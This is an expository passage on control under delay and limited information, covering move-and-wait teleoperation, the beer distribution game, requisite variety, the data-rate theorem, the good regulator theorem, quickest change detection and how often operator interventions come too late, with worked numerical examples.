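### Moving and waiting

People seldom correct continuously, even when feedback arrives without delay. A driver on a straight road moves the wheel slightly, watches what happens and moves it again. Engineers call this intermittent control. The psychologist Kenneth Craik described the human operator as an "intermittent correction servo" in a paper published in 1947, after his death.

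This habit deals with delay without requiring a weak correction or an accurate model. The bather turns the tap once, by their best guess, and then waits 4 seconds. The water they feel next shows the full result of that turn. If each turn is a fifth too small, the error falls from 10 degrees to 2 after the first wait and to 0.4 after the second. Swings don't grow as long as each turn is less than twice what is needed, because the bather never acts on a reading that leaves out the effect of an earlier turn.

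Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, had people grasp a small block with a remote-controlled device under delays of up to 3.2 seconds. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, extended the work to more complex tasks and found that most operators adopted a "move-and-wait" strategy without being told to. They made a movement without feedback (open-loop), then waited to see the result before making the next.

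Each wait adds roughly one delay to the time a task takes, so Ferrell could use data he had collected without a delay to predict how long a task would take with one. If a task takes 10 seconds without delay and requires five waits, a delay of 3.2 seconds adds about 16 seconds, plus some reaction time. The number of waits depends on how precise the work has to be.

Ferrell's device could only move in two directions and grasp. In *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, a thesis that Sheridan supervised, Black (1970) asked whether the result would hold for a mechanical arm that copied the natural movements of the operator's arm and hand. Three students new to such equipment worked the arm while watching it on a television screen. Black ran one length of videotape through two recorders, and the time it took to travel from the recording head to the playback head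 delayed the picture by 3.5 seconds. He hung drapes around the operators so that they could not see the arm directly, and played noise into their earphones so that they could not hear its motors.

The students stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and fitted a plate over a peg, with a coarse and a fine version of each task. They completed 360 trials, half of them with the delay. All three moved and waited, as did everyone in Black's preliminary tests, though nobody had suggested it to them. Their first movements were too large in every direction, but the overshoot decreased with practice. Completion time again rose in proportion to the number of waits. The delay affected the final positioning most, where the operators needed many small movements, each followed by a wait.

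Waiting was hard work because the operators had to hold the control still for 3.5 seconds at a time, and even breathing could shift it. A move-and-wait operator needs the machine to stay where it is between commands, but in these experiments the operator's arm sometimes moved it.

The task also has to stay unchanged while the operator waits. A wooden block does not move in that time, but the excess heat in the vat doubles every 10 minutes whether or not anyone acts on it. Some work also has to keep to a pace. In *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, a study related to remote surgery, people guided a robot arm along a path with delays of up to 2.5 seconds. In early trials they began to move and pause, so the experimenters set a time limit and a pace to prevent it.

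A driver who must keep going faces the same restriction. Leslie, Bennigson and Kahn (1966), in *Predictor Aided Tracking in a System with Time Delay*, studied thirty people following a course at 2 to 5 miles an hour while their commands took 2.6 seconds to reach the vehicle. At the highest speed, the vehicle travels almost 6 metres in that time. Leslie and colleagues tested a predictor, which saves the driver from having to work out what their last few commands will do.

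### The beer distribution game

Black's operators could see that the arm had not yet moved, and they knew that only they were moving it. People do much worse when the effects of their decisions mix with other people's. In the working paper *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1987; journal version 1989), Sterman analysed a board game in which four players run a beer supply chain. The retailer orders from a wholesaler, the wholesaler from a distributor and the distributor from a factory. Beer arrives three or four weeks after it is ordered, or later if the supplier has run out.

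Each player begins with 12 cases in stock. Holding a case costs 50 cents a week, and owing a customer a case costs a dollar. The players may not confer, and only the retailer sees what the customers want. Customers buy four cases a week at first. In week 5 this rises to eight and stays there for the rest of the game, which runs about 36 weeks.

If a retailer had known that demand had settled at eight cases a week, it could have ordered eight a week from then on and added 16 cases once. The extra 16 would have replaced the stock lost over about four weeks, while deliveries continued at four cases and customers took eight. The players did not know that demand had settled, so some excess was to be expected, but they ordered far more than caution would explain. Orders at the factory peaked at 32 cases a week on average, a rise seven times as large as the rise in customer demand. The typical player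 first fell deep into backlog and then accumulated unwanted stock, somewhat like Wiener's bottle manufacturer.

Sterman had records from 48 games with 192 players but analyzed only the 11 games, with 44 players, whose records were accurate enough. The teams' costs averaged ten times those of a simple ordering rule that used the same limited information. The true gap is probably wider, since the games he discarded tended to have the most extreme swings and the highest costs, and the rule was not necessarily the best possible.

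The players gave too little weight to beer that was already on its way. Sterman fitted a formula to each player's orders, with a weight that would be 1 if the player took full account of the beer on order and 0 if they ignored it. The average weight was 0.34, and only five of the 44 players had a weight above two thirds. He compared such people to a diner who orders another meal every time the waiter passes because they are still hungry.

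Two factory managers show how much it matters to count orders that have not yet arrived. The manager on a team called Grizzly ordered about 65 per cent of the shortfall every week and ignored earlier orders. Beer took three weeks to brew, so the manager had ordered nearly twice what was needed before any of it arrived. In terms of the shower example, *kT* was close to 2. The factory's orders reached 50 cases a week, and its stock later reached 69 cases. The manager of the Suds factory faced even larger demands from the distributor but counted everything on order and corrected about a third of the gap each week. That factory's orders rose by less than the distributor's, so its manager damped the swing.

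The best settings Sterman found for his formula corrected the entire gap every week and counted all the beer on order. With these settings, the formula can correct firmly, like the Smith predictor, because it accounts for earlier corrections that have not yet taken effect.

Knowing about the delay did not prevent the swings. The game leader explained the steps beforehand, and players could see markers on the board for the beer in transit. Afterwards, most of them blamed the customers. Asked to sketch what the customers had ordered, they typically drew a large wave peaking at 12 to 40 cases, and some refused to believe the true figures. Few suggested that their own orders had caused the swings. A player who blames the customers will try to forecast their orders better next time, but Sterman points out that even a perfect forecast is not enough for a manager who ignores the beer on order.

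### Fighting fires with late reports

Players in the beer game face several kinds of delay at once. Brehmer and Elg (2005), in *Heuristics in dynamic decision making*, distinguish three that a fire chief would recognise. Dead time is the time before a crew begins to respond to an order. The time constant is the time the crew needs to reach the fire and bring it under control, while the fire continues to spread. Information delay is the time between the crew's success and the chief hearing of it. A chief waiting for news at headquarters may not be able to tell which of these delays is causing the silence.

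The psychologist Berndt Brehmer studied all three delays with a computer simulation of a forest fire, in which participants act as fire chief and send fire-fighting units across a map. Brehmer and Nählinder summarise his earlier results in *Achieving what cannot be done* (2004). Participants learned to cope with the time the units took to travel and work by sending many of them quickly, but had considerable problems with dead time and delayed reports. Brehmer and Nählinder suggest that this is because people can see units crossing a map but have to infer that a report is old.

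Sending many units quickly is sensible when a fire is growing, because it will be larger by the time they arrive. Brehmer and Nählinder tested whether people had learned how many units were enough. Ten students fought 28 simulated fires each, including near ones that needed one unit and distant ones that needed four. They sent an average of 3.2 units to the near fires and 4.2 to the distant ones. They also moved units around the map before any fire broke out, to shorten the distance to later fires. When a second experiment, with forty students, prevented this, performance was worse and the students no longer matched the number of units to the fire.

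Placing units in advance is a reasonable strategy because it shortens the delay, so the fire chief has less need to predict. Brehmer and Elg point out that many American cities do much the same by locating fire stations so that crews can reach any house within a set number of minutes.

Practice did not significantly improve the students' predictions. Brehmer and Elg trained 46 students on 60 fires, each of which needed either one unit or two. After every decision, the program showed whether it was right and, if it was wrong, gave the correct answer and played out the fire. In the test that followed, the students still had not learned the time constants. They tended to send more than the minimum, to be safe. This was the easiest of the three delays, with the units in plain view and a correction after every mistake, so there is little reason to expect practice alone to teach people to allow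 for late reports.

Black's operators improved with practice, but they could wait for the visible result of each movement and know they had caused it. In more complicated tasks, people seem to need help understanding how the system responds. *Alternative Conceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Environments* describes an experiment in which people managed simulated software projects. Earlier studies had found that showing people the outcomes of their decisions did not improve their performance in such tasks. In this experiment, those who received cognitive feedback, which is information that helps people see how the parts of a task affect one another, did best, followed by those who received guidance in advance.

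## How much information a controller needs

Information can arrive promptly and still contain too little detail to act on. A warning lamp may light the instant anything goes wrong, but if it looks the same for every fault, the operator has to guess the remedy. Since the 1950s, mathematicians and engineers have worked out how much information a controller, human or automatic, needs. They usually measure it in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so picking out one of eight equally likely possibilities takes three bits.

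### Requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, stated the law of requisite variety in 1956. Variety means the number of distinct possibilities. Ashby explained the law through a game played on a table of letters. One player represents the disturbances and picks a row. The other represents the regulator, sees the row, and picks a column. The letter where the row and column cross is the outcome.

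| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance 1 | a | b |
| Disturbance 2 | b | a |
| Disturbance 3 | c | d |
| Disturbance 4 | d | c |

The regulator can produce outcome *a* against the first two disturbances but not against the last two. At best, it can narrow the four possible outcomes to two, such as *a* and *c*.

The law applies to tables in which no outcome appears twice in the same column. If there are *c* columns, each outcome can appear in at most *c* rows. With *r* rows, the regulator is therefore left with at least *r*/*c* different outcomes, which here is 4/2 = 2. This limit follows from counting, so better machinery cannot remove it. Whether a real machine fits such a table must be checked separately.

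Suppose a machine can develop eight kinds of fault, and its operator has eight buttons, each of which cures one of them. Pressing the same button for two different faults always gives two different results. If a display identified the fault, the operator could cure all eight. But this display has only two lamps, one for faults 1 to 4 and the other for faults 5 to 8. The operator can choose only one button for each lamp, so at least 8/2 = 4 different outcomes remain. If the operator presses button 1 for the first lamp and button 5 for the second, six of the eight faults go uncured.

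*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) distinguishes intrinsic variety, which is what a system can do, from effective variety, which is what it will do given what it can sense. A heater too weak for a blizzard lacks intrinsic variety. An operator with eight buttons and two lamps has an intrinsic variety of eight but an effective variety of two, and adding buttons would not increase the effective variety.

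Pressing buttons at random would not help either, although the operator would then use all eight. *Towards Quantum Cybernetics* (2015) restates the law in a form that shows why:

*H*(outcomes) ≥ *H*(faults) − *I*(faults; remedies).

*H* is entropy, the uncertainty in bits, and *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Eight equally likely faults have an entropy of 3 bits. The lamps give the operator at most 1 bit of information about the fault, so at least 2 bits of uncertainty remain, the same as for four equally likely outcomes. Random presses have plenty of variety but no mutual information with the fault.

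The condition about columns matters for a stop switch because stopping the machine may turn all eight faults into the same outcome, a machine at rest. Ashby allowed for such cases. If an outcome can appear up to *k* times in a column, the minimum falls to *r*/(*kc*). With *k* = 8, a single response can be enough, as it was for the smoking washing machine.

A display therefore has to distinguish only between faults that call for different actions. If four of the eight faults needed one remedy and four needed another, two lamps would be enough, one for each remedy. If the lamps instead showed which half of the machine the fault was in, and each half had two faults needing each remedy, the display would still give one bit of information about the fault but none about which remedy to use.

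The law also counts outcomes without judging them. The four that remain might all be tolerable, or one might be an explosion.

### Observability

Adding indicator lamps helps only if the sensors behind them pick up the state that matters. A state is observable if someone can work it out from enough measurements and a correct account of how the system behaves. Rudolf Kálmán introduced the term to control engineering around 1960.

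If a train is moving at constant speed, a signalman who receives its position every second can work out its speed from two readings. If he receives only its speed, he cannot work out where it is, however frequent or precise the readings are, because a train one kilometre away would give the same readings as one ten kilometres away.

Engineers can test whether the state of a linear system is observable. Let **x** be the list of the system's *n* state variables, which each step changes to *A***x**, and let the sensors measure *C***x**. The state is observable if the matrix made by stacking *C*, *CA*, and so on up to *CA*^(*n*−1) has rank *n*, meaning that *n* of its rows are linearly independent. For the train, the state is position and speed, so *n* is 2. Measuring position gives the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are independent, so the state is observable. Measuring speed gives (0, 1) twice,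 so the rank is 1 and the state is not observable.

The bottle factory's unsold stock is unobservable in the same way, because a counter on the production line gives the same readings whether customers buy every bottle or none. The patient with ataxia uses his sight to make up for a lost measurement. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators had many instruments, but some misled them about the state that mattered.

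A part of a system that can't be observed from the measurements is harmless if it settles by itself, but if it grows, no controller can keep it in check using those measurements alone.

The test gives a yes or no answer and assumes perfect readings. If each position reading may be wrong by up to a metre either way, the train's speed calculated from two readings a second apart may be wrong by up to 2 metres a second either way. Taking the readings ten seconds apart reduces this to 0.2 metres a second, but the signalman has to wait ten seconds. If the train brakes during that time, he gets its average speed over the ten seconds, which may differ from its current speed.

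### The data-rate theorem

A controller needs a steady supply of information to correct an error that keeps growing. Suppose a process's temperature is within 4 degrees of its target, and any error doubles every second. Each second, the controller receives a message and immediately corrects the temperature.

A one-bit message can report whether the temperature is too high or too low. The controller then shifts it by 2 degrees towards the target, which brings it within 2 degrees of the target. A second later the error has doubled, so the temperature is again within 4 degrees. One bit a second keeps the uncertainty from growing but does not reduce it. A two-bit message can report which quarter of the range the temperature is in, so the controller can bring it within 1 degree. After the error doubles, the temperature is within 2 degrees, half the original uncertainty.

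In general, if the error grows by a factor *a* in each step and the message has *R* bits, the width of the uncertain range changes by a factor of *a*/2^*R* in each step. It shrinks only if

*R* > log₂ *a*.

New disturbances also affect real processes. Suppose they shift the temperature unpredictably by up to half a degree either way each second, which adds 1 degree to the width of the range. With one bit a second, the range widens by a degree every second without limit. With two bits, it settles at 2 degrees, and with three, at about 1.3 degrees.

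The data-rate theorem extends this to linear systems with many variables. Each independent pattern of error has its own growth factor, and the channel must carry more bits per step than the sum of log₂ of the factor magnitudes that exceed 1. For growth factors of 2, 1.5 and 0.5, the sum is 1 + 0.58, or about 1.58 bits per step, because the third pattern shrinks without control and adds nothing.

According to *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019), Tatikonda and Mitter were among those who proved general versions of the theorem, and Nair and Evans proved one for systems with random disturbances. In nonlinear systems, holding the state near a point and returning it there from any starting state are different problems, so one formula no longer covers both.

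Any practical controller needs more information than this minimum. The simple example assumes that the sender and the controller know the growth factor exactly and share a perfect code, that every message arrives intact, and that the controller can apply a correction of any size.

A channel that sometimes loses messages may have enough capacity on average and still let the error grow very large. Suppose it loses one message in ten at random, and the error doubles with each loss. Three losses in a row happen about once in 1,000 tries and multiply the error by eight. Six in a row happen about once in a million and multiply it by 64. Larger errors are less likely, but their probability falls much more slowly than under a bell curve. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* shows that no controller can do better over a broad class of noisy channels. The paper therefore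 uses a stricter measure than ordinary capacity, one that also accounts for how quickly the receiver becomes sure of older messages. Part II shows that when a system has several growing errors, each needs its own reliable stream of messages.

The theorem sets the minimum rate at which a controller must receive information, but it doesn't limit how late each message can arrive. The excess heat in the chemical vat doubles every ten minutes, so its controller needs only a little more than one bit every ten minutes, however old each message is. An operator can therefore receive information at the required rate but too late to keep the vat safe.

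### What feedback adds to a fixed plan

Some control needs no information from the process at all. Lagging on a pipe keeps the water warm whatever the weather. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, calculated how much more a controller can achieve by observing the system first. They measured success by the reduction in entropy, Δ*H*, and proved that

Δ*H*(closed loop) ≤ Δ*H*(open loop) + *I*(*X*; *C*),

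where *X* is the state of the system, *C* is the controller's choice of action, and the open-loop term is the best that any fixed plan can do. Each bit of information about the system therefore adds at most one bit to the reduction in uncertainty.

Their simplest example is a system with two states and a controller that can either leave the state alone or reverse it. A lamp with a toggle button behaves this way. Suppose someone in the next room wants the lamp off but has no idea whether it is on. Whether or not they press the button, the chance that the lamp ends up off is fifty-fifty. Learning whether the lamp is on, which takes one bit of information, makes success certain.

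With a separate "off" button, the person would need no information, because pressing it leaves the machine off whether it was on or off before. An emergency stop should work the same way, so that an operator who is unsure whether the machine has already stopped can press it again without restarting the machine.

Touchette and Lloyd also considered chaotic processes, in which small differences grow. If every available action spreads the possible states further apart, a fixed plan can only increase the uncertainty. To prevent this, the controller must gain at least as many bits per step as it loses under the action that spreads the states least. If differences double at each step, the minimum is one bit per step, which agrees with the data-rate theorem.

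The bound is firm for a single step. Over many steps it becomes very weak, according to *Information based approach to stochastic control problems* (2019), because adding up the bits from each step leaves out the connection between earlier measurements and the present action. A controller with a record of past readings may do better than its latest reading alone would allow.

Touchette and Lloyd acknowledge that low entropy is only a precondition for control. A bottle factory that reliably makes 10,000 bottles too many every day is highly predictable, but it still misses its production target.

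### How much a person can take in

Zheng and Meister (2024) estimated in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that people act on information at about 10 bits a second, although their senses gather about a billion bits a second. For example, an expert typist types 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second.

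Typing might be slow because fingers are slow, so Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks that separate perception from movement. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and one record-holder studied it for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits a second. Their other figures range from about 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits to 30 to 50 for recognising objects in half a second, with professional play of the video game *StarCraft* at about 10 and reading at 28 to 45.

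Comparing these figures with the data-rate theorem gives a sense of scale, but it is only suggestive. At 10 bits a second, a person could apparently control nine separate errors that each doubled every second, but not ten.

One reason is that the human figure depends on the task and on how the experimenter counts the possibilities. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the figure measures how much uncertainty a person removes each second about the outcome of a given task. In typing, for example, hitting the right key a little harder adds nothing to the figure. Typists also rely on the patterns of English and slow down sharply when typing random letters. An operator facing an unfamiliar fault may be in a situation more like typing random letters than typing English. Displays also rarely encode information as efficiently as the theorem assumes.

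The figure of 10 bits a second may also leave out much of what the body does. According to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but noted that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. Balancing a stick on the palm, which practised people can do, supports his point. The tilt of a uniform stick of length *L* grows exponentially at a rate of √(3*g*/2*L*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For a half-metre stick this rate is 5.4 per second, which requires about 7.8 bits a second to control. The stick can fall forwards or sideways, so the total is about 16 bits a second, which is more than 10.

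The same calculation gives about 35 bits a second for a 10-centimetre pencil stub, which is far harder to balance. But the stub's tilt also grows about elevenfold in a fifth of a second, roughly a person's reaction time. If someone drops the stub, we therefore can't tell from the failure alone whether they had too little information or received it too late.

Supervising a machine is also a different job from stabilising it. In Sheridan's supervisory control, the computer handles the fast errors, and the operator may only have to decide whether to let it continue, which is a single bit of information. Extracting that bit from everything the machine reports is the hard part, and a faster connection to the operator does little to help. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* recounts, Zheng and Meister suggested half in jest that a person typing through a brain implant with a huge number of channels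 might eventually communicate about as fast as by telephone. If designers know in advance which distinctions matter, they can have the machine condense its data into a few lamps. No lamp will indicate a danger they didn't foresee, so the operator has to find it in the raw data at a human pace.

### Whether a controller needs a model

An operator needs some idea of how the machine works to recognise a danger that has no warning lamp. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to have proved more generally that any good regulator must model the system it regulates. Engineers had treated building such a model as one option among several. Conant and Ashby thought the theorem also applied to the brain, which would have to model its surroundings to keep the organism alive.

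In their proof, the state of the system and the regulator's action together determine the outcome. Each state occurs with a fixed probability, and the regulator may choose its action at random, with probabilities that depend on the state. The best regulator minimizes the entropy of the outcomes.

All the actions the best regulator takes in a given state must lead to the same outcome. Suppose instead that two of them led to different outcomes. The regulator could then take the action with the more common outcome more often, which would make the outcomes less evenly spread and lower their entropy. But the best regulator already keeps that entropy as low as possible, so this cannot happen.

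The regulator can therefore keep one action for each state and drop the rest without doing any worse. Its actions are then a function of the system's states, and Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system.

Conant and Ashby proved much less than their title claims. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the proof covers only some good regulators, as John Baez and John Wentworth had noted earlier in blog posts. Conant and Ashby conceded that other regulators may do equally well without being models, but called them unnecessarily complex.

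The word "model" also has a very weak meaning here. A wall chart that pairs each of eight faults with its remedy would qualify, even though nobody could use it to predict what the machine will do next. If one action were best in every state, a regulator that always took that action would qualify too. The proof also defines success only as low entropy in the outcomes, so a regulator that produced the same disaster every time would count as optimal.

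For an operator, the more serious gap is that the proof lets the action depend directly on the true state, which is information the operator with two lamps lacks. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) objects more broadly that the theorem relies on premises highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings.

Conant and Ashby's paper explains that a regulator that responds only to errors can never be perfect, because some error has to occur before it can act. If it detects the cause, it can act before the error occurs. A cow's brain has a centre that generates more heat when the blood cools, but the nerves in the skin usually detect cold air before the blood has cooled. Similarly, a bather who hears the washing machine start can turn the tap before the cold water arrives.

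Good regulation also makes a disturbance hard to detect from the result alone. Passengers on a steady aircraft cannot tell from its motion how much the autopilot is correcting for the wind. A pilot who wants to notice trouble before the autopilot reaches its limit has to watch the autopilot's corrections as well as the aircraft's path.

Later writers have tried to establish the link between control and models more rigorously. In the 1970s, Francis and Wonham proved the internal model principle. As *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) summarises it, a controller that perfectly cancels a whole class of disturbances must contain a copy of the process that generates them. The gentle bather responded only to the present error, and so never quite made up for the failing boiler. A controller that also adds up past errors can remove the shortfall. It ends up turning the tap at a steady rate with no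 error present, and that stored rate is its copy of the boiler's steady decline. *The Algorithmic Regulator* presents its own version, in which the world and the regulator are both deterministic computer programs that exchange data.

Virgo and colleagues repaired the theorem by changing what it means to have a model. They call a regulator good if, from some starting point, it keeps itself and its surroundings within an acceptable set of conditions forever. For each internal state of the regulator, an observer can list the states of the surroundings from which conditions will stay acceptable, and treat that list as the regulator's beliefs. After each action and sensor reading, the list for the regulator's new state includes every possibility that the evidence still allows. Beliefs attributed this way change consistently, as a careful person's would. The proof covers every good regulator in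 deterministic systems that change in steps, but how to extend it to random systems is not obvious.

This generality means that the model may be trivial. A doorstop keeps a door open, so it counts as a good regulator and an observer can attribute beliefs to it. But it has only one internal state, so those beliefs never change. Virgo and colleagues contrast it with a detective, whose knowledge changes with each discovery as they question witnesses and rule out suspects. They therefore reject Conant and Ashby's advice that a designer must always begin by building a model.

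An operator can manage with a chart that lists the response to each fault, as long as the display promptly identifies every fault on the chart. When the readings are old or fit several faults, the operator has to infer what is wrong, and needs a model of the machine good enough to show which possibilities the evidence has ruled out.

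## When an intervention is timely

Ruling out possibilities takes time, and the machine usually keeps running while the operator does it. An intervention is timely if the time required for it is less than the time available. The time available runs from the start of the fault to the point of no return, after which no available intervention prevents the harm. The time required has five parts, so the condition is

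detection + diagnosis + decision + action + effect < time available.

### Where the time goes

Suppose the cooling pump on a chemical vat fails at noon. By 12:30 the contents will be reacting too fast for emergency cooling to control, and at 12:45 the vat will burst. The point of no return is 12:30, so the time available is 30 minutes.

| Part | What happens | Minutes | Ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
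| Detection | The temperature rises far enough above its usual range to set off an alarm | 8 | 12:08 |
| Diagnosis | The operator works out that the gauge is right and the pump has failed | 9 | 12:17 |
| Decision | The supervisor agrees to sacrifice the batch | 3 | 12:20 |
| Action | The operator walks to the emergency valve and opens it | 2 | 12:22 |
| Effect | Cold water fills the jacket and the temperature stops rising | 6 | 12:28 |

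The intervention takes 28 minutes and succeeds with two minutes to spare. If the company replaces the valve with a button on the operator's desk, the action takes a few seconds and the margin grows to almost four minutes. The rest of the intervention still takes 26 minutes. If the alarm then sounds five minutes later, perhaps because the sensor is in a cool corner of the vat, the cooling takes effect at about 12:31 and the vat still bursts.

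Wiener's bottle manufacturer loses time detecting the problem, the sorcerer's apprentice loses time working out what to do, and the driver approaching the wall loses time reacting and braking.

The point of no return can pass without any visible sign. If each unsold bottle costs a manufacturer 10 pence and he makes 10,000 surplus bottles a day, he will use up a £60,000 reserve by day 60. The line keeps running as before, and he goes bankrupt months later.

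Engineers in the process industries use the term "process safety time" for the time between a failure and the hazardous event that follows if no safeguard acts. For the vat this is 45 minutes. Nothing the operator does in the last 15 minutes can help, because the process takes time to respond, so engineers have to set his deadline before then.

Analysts can include that six-minute response on either side of the inequality. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, sets the deadline at the last moment when a safety system can start and still bring the plant to a safe condition. For the vat, this is 12:24, six minutes before the point of no return. The operator opens the valve at 12:22, which again leaves a margin of two minutes. An analyst who left the six minutes out of both sides would overestimate the margin as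 eight minutes.

Operators can sometimes avoid most of the work of diagnosing a fault by acting before equipment fails. *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007), a U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) guide to judging what nuclear plant staff can do during a fire, distinguishes preventive from reactive actions. In a reactive action, the operator notices that, say, a valve has closed by itself, works out why and reopens it. In a preventive action, the crew protects the equipment as soon as they know where the fire is. The drawback is that they sometimes protect equipment that the fire would never have reached.

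### How long it takes to detect a fault

The vat's alarm took eight minutes because the temperature wavers even when nothing is wrong. An alarm set just above the normal temperature would sound sooner after a failure, but it would also give a false alarm on many afternoons. Statisticians call the study of this tradeoff quickest detection. Gary Lorden, whose career Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) trace in *Beyond boundaries*, did much to found the theory. In a popular book, he and Keith Devlin describe the task as determining that "a definite change has occurred, as opposed to normal fluctuations".

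The standard method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in the 1950s. For each new reading, the detector divides the probability of that reading after a fault by its probability in normal running, then adds the logarithm of this ratio to a running total. The detector resets the total to zero if it falls below zero, and raises the alarm if the total reaches a threshold.

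Suppose the vat's readings vary around the normal temperature with a standard deviation of 1 degree, and a fault raises their average by 0.45 degrees. A reading *x* degrees above normal then adds about 0.45*x* − 0.1 to the total. A reading at the normal temperature subtracts 0.1, and one a degree above it adds 0.35. The total drifts down by about 0.1 per reading in normal running, where the reset keeps returning it to zero, and up by about 0.1 per reading after the fault. Without the reset, a thousand normal readings would leave the total near −100, and it would take about a thousand readings after a fault to bring it back to zero.

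The upward drift is the information per observation, *D*, that separates the fault from normal running. Its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. If *G* is the mean number of observations between false alarms, the detection delay is roughly

ln(*G*)/*D*.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains that the detector has to collect ln(*G*) nats of evidence before it may raise an alarm, and that each observation after the fault supplies *D* nats on average. With *G* = 10,000 and *D* = 0.1, the delay is ln(*G*)/*D* = 9.2/0.1, or about 92 observations.

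If the vat's sensor gives one reading a second, this means a false alarm about every 2 hours 47 minutes and a delay of about a minute and a half. Accepting a hundred times more false alarms halves the delay to 46 seconds, but with a false alarm every 100 seconds the operator will hardly be able to work. Lengthening the delay is a better trade-off, because adding 46 seconds to the original minute and a half makes false alarms a hundred times rarer, about one every 12 days.

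Better data help more than either. Five sensors with independent errors supply five times the information of one, which cuts the delay from 92 readings to about 18 with no more false alarms. Five sensors in the same cool corner, or one slow sensor read five times as often, would help much less because the errors would tend to agree.

Lorden proved in 1971 that as false alarms become extremely rare, no method can do better than this formula, and CUSUM achieves it. He judged a detector by its worst case, which according to *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) means the least favourable moment for the fault to begin and the least favourable readings before it. Moshe Pollak later proposed a milder test that assumes only the least favourable moment. *Asymptotically Optimal Change Detection for Unnormalized Pre- and Post-Change Distributions* (2024) cites a stronger result from 1986, in which George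 Moustakides showed that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure for any permitted rate of false alarms.

The formula gives the correct direction for each tradeoff, but only a rough estimate of the delay at ordinary false-alarm rates. For the vat's sensor, a closer approximation gives a delay of about 59 readings instead of 92, because a threshold lower than ln(*G*) is enough to keep false alarms to one in 10,000.

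*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* applies the theory to language models, which sometimes begin to make things up partway through an answer. The detector uses 33 measurements for each token, which is a word or part of a word. The paper estimates that these supply about 3.5 nats per token. Its figures imply a minimum delay of one to two tokens, with a false alarm about every hundred tokens, or several per page. The formula assumes that false alarms are very rare, so it is a weak basis for calculating the minimum delay at this rate. A detector good enough for daily use would need more tokens to detect the onset.

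How many false alarms to accept depends on what they cost. Suppose a fault begins with probability *λ* at each reading, each reading of delay costs *c*, and a false alarm costs *F*. The average cost per reading is then

*F*/*G* + *λc* ln(*G*)/*D*,

which is lowest when *G* = *FD*/(*λc*). If faults occur once in 100,000 readings, *D* is 0.1, and a false alarm costs £100, as does each reading of delay, the best *G* is 10,000. The plant then spends about £1,000 on false alarms for every £9,200 it loses to delay. This calculation suits a fault that spoils product steadily. With a point of no return, delay may cost nothing until it costs everything, and the alarm has to be fast enough to leave time for the remaining parts.

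The detector compares each reading with the one the fault would produce, so nobody can set it up for a danger they have not foreseen.

Diagnosis takes evidence too. Bartroff and Tartakovsky describe a test, which Lorden analysed in 1977, for deciding which of several explanations is true. It compares the explanations in pairs and stops when the evidence favours one over all the others by set margins. The explanation most like the true one therefore usually takes longest to rule out. Suppose a failed pump and a blocked pipe look so similar that each reading supplies only 0.05 nats of evidence to tell them apart. An operator who accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of confusing them needs about ln(1,000)/0.05, or 138 readings, which is more than it took to detect the fault. If the emergency valve deals with both, he doesn't have to tell them apart before using it.

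### How often a response comes too late

The table for the vat gives every part a fixed length, but the same operator may take two minutes to make a diagnosis one day and ten minutes another. The useful figure is therefore the proportion of responses that come too late.

Suppose operators take a median of 4 minutes from the alarm to the end of their response, and have 10 minutes in which to do it. Response times tend to have a long tail of slow cases, so engineers often model them as lognormal, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Let that curve have a standard deviation of 0.8. About two thirds of the responses then take between 1.8 and 8.9 minutes. The proportion that are late is

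1 − Φ(ln(10/4)/0.8) = 1 − Φ(1.15) ≈ 13%,

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. Anyone who compared the typical 4 minutes with the available 10 would have thought there was plenty of time, yet about one response in eight fails.

If the alarm comes 5 minutes late, the operators have 5 minutes left and about 39% of their responses are too late. To get back to 13%, the share when the alarm is on time, they would have to halve their median response time to 2 minutes. A stop button that saves ten seconds would only reduce that share from 12.6% to 12.2%.

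Because of the slow tail, high reliability also requires a long window. With the same operators, the window would have to be about 15 minutes to keep late responses to 5%, 26 minutes for 1%, and 47 minutes for 0.1%.

Nuclear analysts use a method called the human cognitive reliability/operator reliability experiment. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* describes how it separates the whole time window, the delay before the operator receives a cue, the median response time and the time needed to carry out the action. This is useful because different people can improve each one. An instrument engineer can make the cue arrive earlier, while training mostly shortens the response time.

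The calculation above treats a late alarm and a slow operator as independent, but they often share a cause. In an example from the NRC's fire guide, a fire corrupts a pressure signal that the plant's computer uses to calculate how far the coolant is from boiling. Both readings are then wrong but may look normal together, so the operator takes longer to detect the problem and longer to diagnose it. The median response time also depends on the job, since someone who has only been watching a machine tends to respond more slowly than someone who has been operating it.

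### When engineers may rely on an operator

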